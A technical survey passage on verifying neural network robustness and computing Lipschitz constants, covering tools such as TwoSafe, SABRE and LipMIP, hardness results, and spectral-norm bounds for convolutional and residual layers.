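Even a tight bound can give a guarantee that covers few real inputs. For the MNIST network with 2,077 neurons, the bound for shifts of one to three pixels in each direction was 99%, but the most confident images in the dataset reached only 42% confidence on average. The guarantee for shifts therefore covers almost no real digits. The bound for small pixel changes was only 25%, so that guarantee covers some of them.

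The bounds can differ greatly between target classes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen blackened a five-by-five-pixel square near the centre of the image. With this change, a digit that another network classified as 5 could become a 4 only if its margin was at most about 2, but it could become a 0 with a margin of up to about 13. Testing a finite set of images cannot establish these upper limits.

### TwoSafe and the encoding of nearby pairs

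In 2026, Athavale and colleagues replaced the 2024 tool with TwoSafe, which uses approximation again but keeps the two copies closely linked. It describes sets of values with zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and several directions, called generators, and contains every point reached from the centre by adding each generator multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Multiplying a zonotope by a weight matrix gives another zonotope without any error. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative has to be approximated, and an extra generator covers the error.

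The difficulty is to describe two different but nearby inputs at the start. Take one input dimension with values in [0, 1] and a tolerance ε of 0.1. Three natural encodings fail, with a, b and c standing for factors between −1 and 1:

- **One shared generator.** If x and y are both 0.5 + 0.5a, they are always equal, so the proof ignores every pair that matters.
- **Independent generators.** If x = 0.5 + 0.5a and y = 0.5 + 0.5b, the pair can differ by up to 1 instead of 0.1, and the resulting bounds are very loose.
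- **Adding the perturbation to one input.** If x = 0.5 + 0.5a and y = x + 0.1b, then y ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. The verifier may report a violation at an input that is outside the domain.

The differential halo zonotope splits the tolerance between the two inputs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

The shared factor a moves both inputs together, while b moves only x and c moves only y, each by at most 0.05. The inputs therefore differ by 0.05b − 0.05c, which never exceeds 0.1 in size, and both stay between 0 and 1. Every permitted pair can also be written this way. For x = 0.30 and y = 0.38, the shared part is 0.34, b is −0.8 and c is 0.8. Athavale and colleagues checked the proof that this encoding is exact with the proof checker Isabelle.

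TwoSafe then carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for the difference between them. At the output, it checks for every pair of different classes whether one copy could confidently choose the first while the other chooses the second. If this is impossible for all pairs, the network is robust. If the approximation is too coarse to decide, TwoSafe divides the problem into smaller parts.

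At this point, TwoSafe splits the generators. If a is at most 0, both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55, and if a is at least 0, they lie between 0.45 and 1. The parts overlap just enough that every permitted pair falls within at least one of them. A local verifier would cut the input range in half, which is unsound for pairs of inputs. Cutting [0, 1] at 0.5 and checking each half separately would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51, because neither half contains both, so a network that changes class at 0.5 could pass.

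Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on a particle classifier for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an aircraft collision-avoidance network (ACAS Xu) and a network for human activity recognition (HAR) from wearable sensors. The time limit was two hours. The table lists the confidence thresholds at which each tool reached a result under two definitions, one that requires confidence on one input and one that requires it on both.

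| Network and radius | TwoSafe, confidence on one input | TwoSafe, confidence on both inputs | 2024 tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC: 16 inputs, 80 ReLUs; 0.001 | Proved at 0.9 and 0.99; timeout at 0.6 to 0.8 | Proved at 0.8 to 0.99; timeout at 0.6 and 0.7 | Spurious counterexamples at 0.6 to 0.9; timeout at 0.99 |
| ACAS Xu: 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs; 0.001 | Proved at 0.7 and 0.99; timeout at 0.6 | Proved at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99 | One input: timeout throughout. Both: spurious counterexamples at 0.6 and 0.7; timeout at 0.99 |
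| HAR: 561 inputs, 500 ReLUs; 0.001 | Proved at 0.6 to 0.99 | Proved at 0.6 to 0.99 | Out of memory |
| HAR, same network; 0.01 | Proved at 0.99; timeout at 0.8 and 0.9; out of memory at 0.6 and 0.7 | Proved at 0.9 and 0.99; timeout at 0.7 and 0.8; real counterexample at 0.6 | Out of memory |

The 2024 tool's spurious counterexamples are pairs it reported as violations although the network handles them correctly. They come from the tool's softmax approximation, whose error grows with the number of classes and reaches 0.40 for five classes. TwoSafe instead uses the margin that a given confidence implies, and it runs the network on any suspected violation before reporting it.

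The number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. At a radius of 0.001, TwoSafe proved the one-input property for HAR in under three seconds at every threshold, without splitting. It took 6,742 seconds at a threshold of 0.7 for ACAS Xu, which is smaller but has six hidden layers, and its hardest proof of the both-inputs property for that network needed 168,798 splits. The HAR network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make other verification problems easier.

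The HAR and LHC proofs cover the full normalized input range, but the ACAS Xu proofs cover only part of it. In that part, TwoSafe's quick check found no input where the network was confident enough for the guarantee to apply, so the ACAS Xu guarantee may be vacuous.

### Splitting on the difference itself

Fukuda and colleagues look for the best way to refine RaVeN's approximation. Their tool, SABRE, verifies global robustness under the bounded-output-change definition using branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases whenever the approximation cannot settle it. SABRE splits on which copy of the network has the larger input at a given neuron, whereas earlier tools split on whether a single ReLU is active in one copy.

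Suppose the inputs to a ReLU in the two copies differ by d, where d is between −0.15 and 0.15. After the ReLU, the difference lies between 0 and d. The straight lines that enclose all these cases also enclose impossible ones. At d = 0, the difference after the ReLU must be zero, but the lines allow anything from −0.075 to 0.075. Splitting on the difference, which means treating d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 as separate cases, removes this error because the lines then fit each case exactly. In a small example network, splitting on one copy's ReLU left the bounds on the output difference at −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference narrowed them to −0.067 and 0.15.

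The method remains incomplete because, even after the split, the difference after the ReLU can take any value between 0 and d. SABRE chooses where to split by estimating how much each option would tighten the final bound.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. RaVeN alone solved 115 and SABRE solved another 204. The other 498 remained unsolved within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. Two variants that split on individual ReLUs added 93 and 98 to RaVeN's total. Choosing the differences at random added 116. Much of SABRE's advantage therefore comes from choosing the right neuron.

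On CIFAR-10, SABRE solved 23 additional problems, fewer than the 28 and 31 solved by the two variants that split on individual ReLUs. The deficit came from the smallest radius, 1/256, where SABRE solved 5 problems and each variant solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE led by 8 to 4. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting an already small difference gains little, and that the CIFAR-10 network has unusually many ReLUs whose state is undecided. A tool that could choose between the two kinds of split might do better, but they leave this to future work.

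In SABRE's image benchmarks, each "global" problem covers all pairs of nearby inputs, but only within a small box around one seed image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, each pixel can differ from the seed by up to a limit that ranges from 2/256 to 12/256. Unlike a local certificate, a proof for such a box compares two inputs that both vary, but it does not cover images outside the box. SABRE's largest network has 9,518 neurons and VHAGaR's has 2,077, but these sizes are not comparable because VHAGaR's bounds apply to every possible image.

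### What sampling can guarantee

Sampling is much faster than any of these methods. One can measure robustness around every image in a dataset, or around random inputs, and report the worst or average result. Any violation found is real, so the worst case in the sample gives a lower bound on the worst case in the domain, but no upper bound.

Sampling can also give a weak lower bound. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen gave their sampling baselines 70,000 inputs each. VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times as high as those from dataset images and 25.6 times as high as those from random inputs. The second figure somewhat exaggerates the difference because the random baseline, like the method it imitates, reported an average over its samples, while VHAGaR looks for a maximum.

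Probabilistic certification instead bounds how often violations occur. If we draw 70,000 independent inputs, check each one reliably and find no violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 23,000 inputs from the same distribution are violations. If the samples were random noise, we learn little about photographs. Whatever the distribution, the bound does not protect against an attacker who chooses the input.

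## How hard is it to compute a Lipschitz constant exactly?

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest gradient norm over its linear regions, so one way to compute it is to visit every region. Large networks have too many regions for this, and several theorems show that, if certain conjectures in complexity theory hold, no fast method works for every network. OpenAI's AI refuted one of those conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026, which weakens some of the theorems but not the main ones.

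### One hidden layer is enough

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, gave the first proof that computing a neural network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Their proof uses the Euclidean norm and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in the class NP, so it can exist only if P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

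Suppose every output weight is 1, so the gradient at an input is the sum of the active units' weight rows. If these rows are linearly independent, every combination of active and inactive units occurs at some input. Finding the steepest region therefore means finding the subset of rows with the longest sum. Scaman and Virmaux show that a fast algorithm for this could also maximize any convex quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard.

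In the example network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2), the longest such sum is (4, 2), but no input has this gradient because the first two ReLUs are never active together. Their weight rows, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), are linearly dependent, so an exact method must also check which combinations of active ReLUs can occur.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) extends the NP-hardness result to every p-norm, including the sum of absolute values (p = 1), the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and the maximum norm (p = ∞).

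### Approximation is hard too

Jordan and Dimakis show that even a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant can be intractable to compute. They construct a network that encodes the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two connected. The network has one input per vertex, where a value near 1 means "chosen" and a value near −1 means "not chosen". It also has one unit per vertex that is active only if the vertex is chosen and none of its neighbours are. At the steepest input, each active unit adds 1 to the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, so the Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm equals the size of the largest independent set.

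Independent set is one of the hardest problems to approximate, so the network's Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate. For networks with d inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true value, for any fixed c > 0. A similar construction gives the same result for p = 1.

Froese and colleagues showed earlier that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the Lipschitz constant of every three-layer network to within a guaranteed multiplicative factor, however large. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of 1,000 must be zero when the true constant is zero, and telling whether a three-layer network's constant is zero is NP-hard. The argument needs the third layer because a fast test can determine whether a two-layer network always outputs zero.

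Deciding whether a network's Lipschitz constant is zero is NP-hard, which also limits certified upper bounds. A valid upper bound can be zero only if the constant is zero, so a polynomial-time method that returned zero for every network with a constant of zero would solve this problem. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method therefore returns a positive bound for some three-layer network whose output never changes. These networks are worst cases built for a proof, and they don't show how loose the bounds are for trained networks.

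### Does it help to have few inputs?

A network with few inputs has far fewer regions than conceivable activation patterns. A hidden layer with 1,000 units has 2^1000 conceivable patterns, but with two inputs each unit switches along a straight line, and 1,000 lines divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions. With ten inputs, the limit rises to about 3 × 10²³.

Froese and colleagues describe the enumeration for deeper networks. The first hidden layer cuts the input space into regions. Within each region, the inputs to the next layer are linear functions, so its units make further straight cuts, and each later hidden layer does the same. For ℓ layers of weights, d inputs and at most n units per hidden layer, the enumeration takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. The running time is polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed, but d appears in the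 exponent.

A better algorithm would have a running time equal to some function of d multiplied by a power of the network's size that doesn't depend on d. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard with respect to d, even for two-layer networks. It is therefore fixed-parameter tractable only if every problem in the class W[1] is, which most researchers doubt.

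Their proof starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours. The question is whether one can pick one vertex of each colour so that all the chosen vertices are connected to each other. The network has one input per colour, and each vertex has a whole number as its label:

1. For each vertex, three ReLU units produce a narrow spike of height 1 where the input for its colour equals its label. Setting an input close to a label selects that vertex.
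2. For each edge, three more units produce a ridge of height 1 where the inputs for its two colours add up to the sum of its two labels. The labels are chosen so that all such sums differ, so the sum identifies the edge.
3. One extra input, y, moves all the other inputs together. If the graph has a suitable set of vertices, there is a place where one spike for every colour and one ridge for every pair of colours all rise at once as y increases. If it has none, at least one of them is flat at every input.

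With T = k + k(k − 1)/2 spikes and ridges, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² in the first case and at most 8T² − 8 in the second. For three colours, these bounds are 288 and 280. An exact algorithm could distinguish the two cases and so answer the question about the graph.

Depth can also make the problem hard. If the number of layers is unlimited, approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. In the proof, the first layers split one large number into its digits, which then act as separate inputs.

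### The refuted hypothesis

Some of these results, as published, rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be made true, and 2^o(n) time grows more slowly than every exponential function of n. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. P versus NP is still open.

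| Result | Assumption it needs | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No fast exact algorithm for two layers, in any p-norm | P ≠ NP | None |
| No fast approximation within d^(1−c), for p = 1 and p = ∞ | P ≠ NP, though published under the hypothesis | None |
| No fast approximation within any factor, for three layers | P ≠ NP | None |
| No algorithm that keeps d out of the exponent | FPT ≠ W[1] | One argument for the assumption is gone |
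| Enumerating regions is essentially optimal | Exponential Time Hypothesis | The result loses its support |

The theorem in the second row needs only P ≠ NP, although Jordan and Dimakis state it under the hypothesis. They take the hardness of independent set from David Zuckerman, who proved in 2007 that approximating the equivalent clique problem this closely is NP-hard, and their own construction takes only polynomial time. Froese and colleagues also describe the theorem as an NP-hardness result.

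FPT, in the fourth row, is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. The hypothesis implies that FPT and W[1] differ, but they could still differ if it is false. The W[1]-hardness proofs don't depend on the hypothesis, and they rule out a fixed exponent if the two classes differ.

The last row concerns a claim that Froese and colleagues derived from the hypothesis before it was refuted, in the September 2026 version of their paper. If the hypothesis were true, the exponent would have to grow in proportion to d, as it does in enumeration. Without it, their argument no longer rules out an algorithm whose exponent grows like the square root of d. The refutation does not provide such an algorithm, because translating a Lipschitz problem into 3-SAT can make it much larger, and an algorithm that is subexponential in the size of the 3-SAT problem may still be slower than enumeration.

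### Input-convex networks

The problem is easier for input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative. Such a network computes a convex function, and a small set of linear inequalities describes the polytope spanned by its gradients. For p = 1, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute partial derivative, which Froese and colleagues find by solving two linear programs per input, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. For the maximum norm, they solve one linear program for every combination of signs, or 2^d for d inputs. This is practical only when d is small, but the running time now grows as a power of the network's size that no longer depends on d.

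Computing the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is hard even for input-convex networks, because the networks in Scaman and Virmaux's hardness proof have output weights of 1 and are therefore input-convex. With one hidden layer and few inputs, a good approximation is still possible. Froese and colleagues use a randomized method to replace a long list of weight vectors with a short one that has nearly the same range of possible sums, and then enumerate the sums.

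The example network is not input-convex, because its second output weight is −1.

### LipMIP: backpropagation as an optimization problem

Jordan and Dimakis built LipMIP, which computes exact Lipschitz constants by mixed-integer programming. VHAGaR uses the same kind of optimization to verify robustness. Both encode how a network computes its output, and LipMIP also encodes how backpropagation computes the gradient.

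The gradient does not exist at kinks, so Jordan and Dimakis use the generalized Jacobian, which contains the limits of the gradients at nearby differentiable points and all weighted averages of those limits. The input (0.5, 1) lies on the boundary between regions where the example network has gradients (0, 2) and (2, 2), so the generalized Jacobian there contains every vector (t, 2) with t from 0 to 2. The longest is (2, 2), which is the gradient in one of the two regions. In general, including the kinks does not change the maximum gradient length, because a weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them.

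Backpropagation can return a slope outside this set. For example, PyTorch gives a slope of 2 at zero for 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), but the true slope is always 1 because exactly one of the two ReLUs is active on either side of zero. The error occurs because the chain rule treats the two ReLUs as independent. If their slopes at zero are a and b, each between 0 and 1, the chain rule gives 2 − a − b, which can be anything from 0 to 2.

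To rule out such cases, Jordan and Dimakis require the network to be in general position. Each unit is at its kink on some set of inputs, and each additional unit must reduce the dimension of the intersection of these sets by one. With two inputs, the kinks of two units may cross at a point, but three may not meet there. With one input, no two units may share a kink, which excludes the function above. In general position, every combination of states at a kink also occurs in a neighbouring region, so the chain rule gives exactly the generalized Jacobian.

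Randomly chosen weights satisfy this condition with probability one, but deliberately designed networks may not. If a network has no biases, the kinks of all its first-layer units pass through the origin, which violates the condition when there are more units than inputs. When the condition fails, LipMIP's answer is still an upper bound, but it may be too high.

LipMIP builds its optimization problem in four steps:

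1. **Find limits.** Starting from a bounded domain, such as a box, it computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input z of every ReLU. Some units turn out to be always active or always inactive.
2. **Encode the forward pass.** Each remaining unit gets a variable a that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. The constraint l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a ties a to the sign of z. (The inequalities printed in the paper's appendix for this step appear to contain an error, since they exclude values of z between −1 and 0.)
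3. **Encode the backward pass.** Backpropagation starts from the output weights and multiplies by a at each unit. If v is the value that arrives at a unit, with limits l′ and u′, the product w = a·v follows from the linear constraints l′a ≤ w ≤ u′a and v − u′(1 − a) ≤ w ≤ v − l′(1 − a).
4. **Maximize the norm of the gradient.** For changes measured in the maximum norm, this is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. For p = 1, it is the largest of them. Linear constraints can express both, but not the Euclidean norm.

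The same variable a appears in both passes, so the solver searches only over gradients that occur at actual inputs. In the example network, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is (2a₁ + 2a₂, 2a₃). If each a could be chosen freely, the sum of the absolute values of its entries would reach 6. But a₁ = 1 requires x1 to be at least 1/2, and a₂ = 1 requires it to be at most −1/2, so they cannot both be 1. The maximum is therefore 4, which is the true Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm.

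If a can also take fractional values, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve. At x1 = 0, both a₁ and a₂ can then be 2/3, which gives a bound of 4.67. This is a valid upper bound, but the linear program partly allows the impossible pattern again.

LipMIP needs a bounded domain because step 2 requires finite limits. For images, the cube of all pixel values between 0 and 1 is bounded and contains every image, so the method can in principle give a global guarantee. But Jordan and Dimakis used much smaller regions for images. On networks with 60 hidden units that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for a ball of radius 0.1 in the maximum norm. For networks with ten inputs and 70 hidden units, it took 39 seconds over the entire unit cube.

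Jordan and Dimakis also tested networks with 120 hidden units and 100 classes, again on balls of radius 0.1. Computing the constant for each score difference separately took 98 seconds. A single problem that covered all the differences took 6 seconds, but its bound was almost five times as high. They do not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers.

Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. In one set of tests on synthetic data, a bound that was 70% too high took 15 seconds, one that was 9% too high took 51 seconds, and the exact constant took 60 seconds.

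### Branch and bound

Branch-and-bound methods search for the steepest region without encoding the whole network as one optimization problem. They bound the gradient over the whole domain, split the domain according to whether some unit is active, and bound each part again. They discard any part whose upper bound is no higher than a slope already found at some input. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick and colleagues, 2021) does this for ReLU networks, and Splittgerber's *ExLipBaB* extends it to other piecewise linear networks.

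In the example network, all three units are undecided at first, so the partial derivatives lie between 0 and 4 and between 0 and 2. The Euclidean bound is 4.47. Splitting on the first unit gives two parts:

- If it is active, x1 is at least 1/2, so the second unit is inactive. The first partial derivative is 2 and the other is at most 2, which gives a bound of 2.83.
- If it is inactive, only the second and third units can contribute. Both partial derivatives are at most 2, and the bound is again 2.83.

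The gradient at (1, 1) has length 2.83, so 2.83 is the exact constant. Finding it took one split, although the network has six regions. The calculation also works directly with the Euclidean norm. In the worst case, the number of parts still doubles with every undecided unit.

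## How good a bound does multiplying layer norms give?

Multiplying the spectral norms of a network's weight matrices gives an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The calculation takes well under a second even for networks far too large for the exact methods. However, the bound is often much too high, and the excess can grow exponentially with depth.

### The product bound

Szegedy and colleagues described this bound in 2013. To prove it, take two inputs and follow the distance between them through the network. A layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns x and y into Wx + b and Wy + b. The bias cancels in the difference, so the distance grows by a factor of at most the spectral norm ‖W‖. The ReLU that follows never enlarges a difference. Repeating the argument for all K weight matrices gives

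L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

In the example network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2), moving x1 by 1 changes the inputs to the three units by (2, −2, 0), which has length √8, and moving x2 by 1 changes them by (0, 0, 1), which has length 1. These changes are perpendicular, so ‖W₁‖ is the larger length, √8. The output weights W₂ = (1, −1, 2) have length √6. The product bound is √48, or about 6.93, while the true Lipschitz constant is about 2.83. At the input (1, 1), where the output is 3, the product bound gives a certified radius of 0.43, compared with 1.06 for the true constant.

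The excess has two causes. First, multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that the first layer sends the input direction it stretches most to the direction the next layer responds to most. Here the first layer stretches x1 most and sends it in the direction (1, −1, 0), but the output layer responds most to (1, −1, 2), about 55 degrees away. The linear map W₂W₁, which is what the network would be with all units active, accounts for this mismatch. It gives the impossible gradient (4, 2), with length 4.47. The second cause is inactive units, which account for the rest of the excess.

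Inactive units can make a network steeper. The function 3 relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) has a slope of 1 when both units are active but a slope of 3 between 0 and 1, where only the first is. The norm of the linear map is therefore not a valid upper bound in general.

### How the excess compounds with depth

For a network that only copies its input, the bound can double with each hidden layer. Since relu(x) − relu(−x) = x, hidden layers with two units each can pass a number on unchanged. The first and last weight matrices have norm √2, and each matrix between two hidden layers has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and norm 2. With k hidden layers the product is 2^k, so ten hidden layers give a bound of 1,024 for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The directions match perfectly in this network, so all of the excess comes from inactive units.

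The overestimate from mismatched directions also grows with depth. Scaman and Virmaux analyze this using singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its perpendicular principal directions. The largest is the spectral norm. If it is much larger than the others, each layer responds to essentially one input direction and produces essentially one output direction. When one layer's output direction and the next layer's input direction are independent and random, and the layers are wide, the two overlap by only about 1/π, even with the most favourable choice of active units. Each activation layer then makes the product about π times too large, so the bound for a network with five weight matrices, and therefore four activation layers, is about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large.

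That calculation is a best case for improving on the product. If each matrix's second singular value is a tenth of its largest, the theorem guarantees a reduction to a factor of 0.54 per activation layer instead of 0.32, and if it is half, the theorem guarantees no reduction. Still, the gap between the product and the measured slope does grow rapidly with depth in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux compared the two on small networks with two inputs, using a grid search to find the steepest slope. The product was about 5 times that slope with four layers and over 1,000 times with ten.

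### Estimating the norm of a dense layer

The usual way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each principal direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most stretched direction soon dominates. The length of Wv then estimates ‖W‖. For W₁ in the example, starting from equal parts of x1 and x2 gives successive estimates of 2.12, 2.809 and 2.8281. The true value is 2.8284.

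Power iteration's estimates approach the spectral norm from below, because a matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm. If the iteration stops early, the supposed upper bound may be too low. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close. Leino and colleagues use power iteration for their certificates, so the certificates depend on how well it has converged.

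*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value each time. After any number of repetitions, one can take the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and then take a root to undo the squaring. This gives an upper bound because the Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. The bound tightens because repeated squaring makes the other singular values negligible by comparison. For W₁, the successive bounds are 3, 2.839 and 2.8285.

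Delattre and colleagues compared power iteration with Gram iteration on random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. After 100 rounds, which took 10 milliseconds, power iteration's estimate was still 0.14% too low on average. Ten rounds of Gram iteration took 2 milliseconds and gave an estimate that was 0.0007% too high. A full singular value decomposition took 1.5 seconds.

### Convolutional layers

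A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. Images and hidden layers can have several channels, such as the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and the kernel has weights for every pair of input and output channels. The operation is linear, so it corresponds to a matrix, which is much larger than the kernel. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 56-by-56 image, a 3-by-3 kernel contains 36,864 weights, while the matrix has about 40 billion entries.

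Power iteration can avoid building this matrix. Scaman and Virmaux note that for a linear layer f, the product WᵀWx is the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖², which standard deep learning software can compute. The amount of computation still grows with the size of the image.

Fourier methods use the fact that a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately if the image wraps around at its edges. For an n-by-n image, the Fourier transform breaks the layer's large matrix into n² small ones, each with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's spectral norm is the largest of their norms. In one dimension, for example, a kernel that subtracts each pixel from the next doubles the size of the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1. No pattern grows more, so the norm is 2. Singular value decomposition computes the norms of the small matrices exactly, while Gram iteration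 bounds them.

Delattre and colleagues also tested two bounds that take less computation. "Fantastic four" rearranges the kernel into a matrix in four ways, takes the smallest of the four norms and multiplies it by a constant. The other is a closed formula based on the theory of Toeplitz matrices, whose entries are constant along each diagonal. For two image classifiers, ResNet18 and the much deeper ResNet152, the table compares each method's bound with the bound from 100 rounds of power iteration.

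| Method | ResNet18 bound, relative to power iteration | ResNet152 bound, relative to power iteration | Time for ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform and Gram iteration | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.04 s |
| Fourier transform and exact decomposition | 1.47 | 1.92 | 185 s |
| Fantastic four | 88 | 84,000 | 0.5 s |
| Closed formula | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁹⁶ | 0.04 s |

For individual layers of ResNet18, the closed formula was between 1.4 and 7.7 times too high. These errors multiply across layers, which makes the resulting bound useless. Gram iteration gave the same 1.47 as the exact decomposition, so that excess must come from power iteration's underestimates and from the methods treating the edges of the image differently.

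Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, which can make the Fourier value slightly too low. For one ResNet18 layer it was 4.39, but power iteration with zero padding, which approaches the norm from below, had reached 4.41. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) proves that multiplying the value by a correction factor gives a guaranteed upper bound. For a 3-by-3 kernel and a 224-by-224 image, the factor after five Gram iterations is about 1.005. The paper also applies Gram iteration directly to zero-padded layers by repeatedly convolving the kernel with itself.

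In *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) derive a bound that does not depend on the size of the image. They treat the kernel as a four-dimensional table K, with two dimensions for the channels and two for the kernel's height h and width w. Its tensor norm ‖K‖ is the largest absolute value obtainable by multiplying K by one unit vector per dimension, where the vectors may have complex entries. The layer's spectral norm lies between ‖K‖ and √(hw) · ‖K‖. The upper bound is therefore at most three times the true norm for a 3-by-3 kernel, and it is never worse than the fantastic four bound.

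In one dimension, the subtracting kernel (−1, 1) has a tensor norm of √2, and multiplying this by √2 for its width of 2 gives a bound of exactly 2. The kernel (1, 0), which only copies pixels, gets a bound of 1.41, but its true norm is 1. A search similar to power iteration computes the tensor norm, and it can stop at a local maximum and return a value that is too low. Grishina and colleagues recommend restarting the search several times, but this does not rule out the error.

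### Activations, pooling, normalization and residual connections

The product bound also needs a Lipschitz constant for every other kind of layer. ReLU and tanh have a constant of 1. Luo and colleagues correct the sigmoid's constant from 1 to 1/4 and give about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Twelve GELU layers therefore multiply the bound by about 4.3.

Max pooling replaces each window of pixels with its largest value. Scaman and Virmaux give its Lipschitz constant as 1, which is correct if the windows do not overlap. With 3-by-3 windows that move two pixels at a time, one pixel can belong to four windows. Raising that pixel by 1 can raise four outputs by 1 each, a Euclidean change of 2, and 2 is the exact constant. The rule that Delattre and colleagues quoted in 2023 gives 4, which is a valid bound but twice the exact value. Average pooling reduces distances, and its constant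 is 1/2 over separate windows of four pixels.

After training, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a fixed number, γ/√(σ² + ε), where γ is a learned scale, σ² is the channel's variance estimated from the training data, and ε is a small constant. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of these numbers, so a channel with low variance can make it large. If the preceding layer is a convolution, merging the two linear operations before computing the norm never makes the bound worse.

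A residual block computes x + φ(x), where φ is a group of layers. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so the block's constant is at most 1 + Lip(φ). This rule doesn't account for cancellation between the two terms. For φ(x) = −x/2, it gives 1.5, but the true constant is 0.5. The bounds of consecutive blocks multiply, so ten blocks with Lip(φ) = 1 have a bound of 1,024. The rule for residual networks in the 2023 paper's appendix appears to leave out a factor. For two blocks that each double their input, it gives 3, but the true constant is 4. For networks with arbitrary skip connections, Luo and colleagues multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add the products.

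### Writing ReLU as half the identity

The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU never increases a distance. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, get a tighter bound from the identity relu(z) = ½z + ½|z|. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives

f(x) = ½W₂(W₁x + b₁) + ½W₂|W₁x + b₁| + b₂

The first term is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is ½‖W₂W₁‖. In the second term, taking absolute values never increases a distance, so its constant is at most ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. Adding the two gives

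L ≤ ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖)

In the example, this is (4.47 + 6.93) / 2 = 5.70. The improvement comes from the linear half, which accounts for how well the two layers' directions match.

For a network with three weight matrices, one splits each ReLU in the same way:

L ≤ ¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖)

The number of terms doubles with each added layer, but a recursive formula avoids listing them. For ten weight matrices, it needs 55 norms instead of 512 terms. On random networks with three weight matrices and at most ten units per layer, the bound averaged 67% of the product of the layer norms.

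Since one of the terms is the full product, the method can at best halve the bound for each activation layer. It gives no improvement for the network that copies its input, where the directions already match.

### Maximizing over slopes

A different refinement considers which units are active. On any straight line between two inputs, each ReLU changes its output by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the maximum of

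‖W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁‖

where each D is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. The norm is a convex function of each slope, so it is enough to check slopes of exactly 0 or 1. In the example, the steepest choice sets all three to 1, which again gives √20, or 4.47, because the search does not check which combinations can occur.

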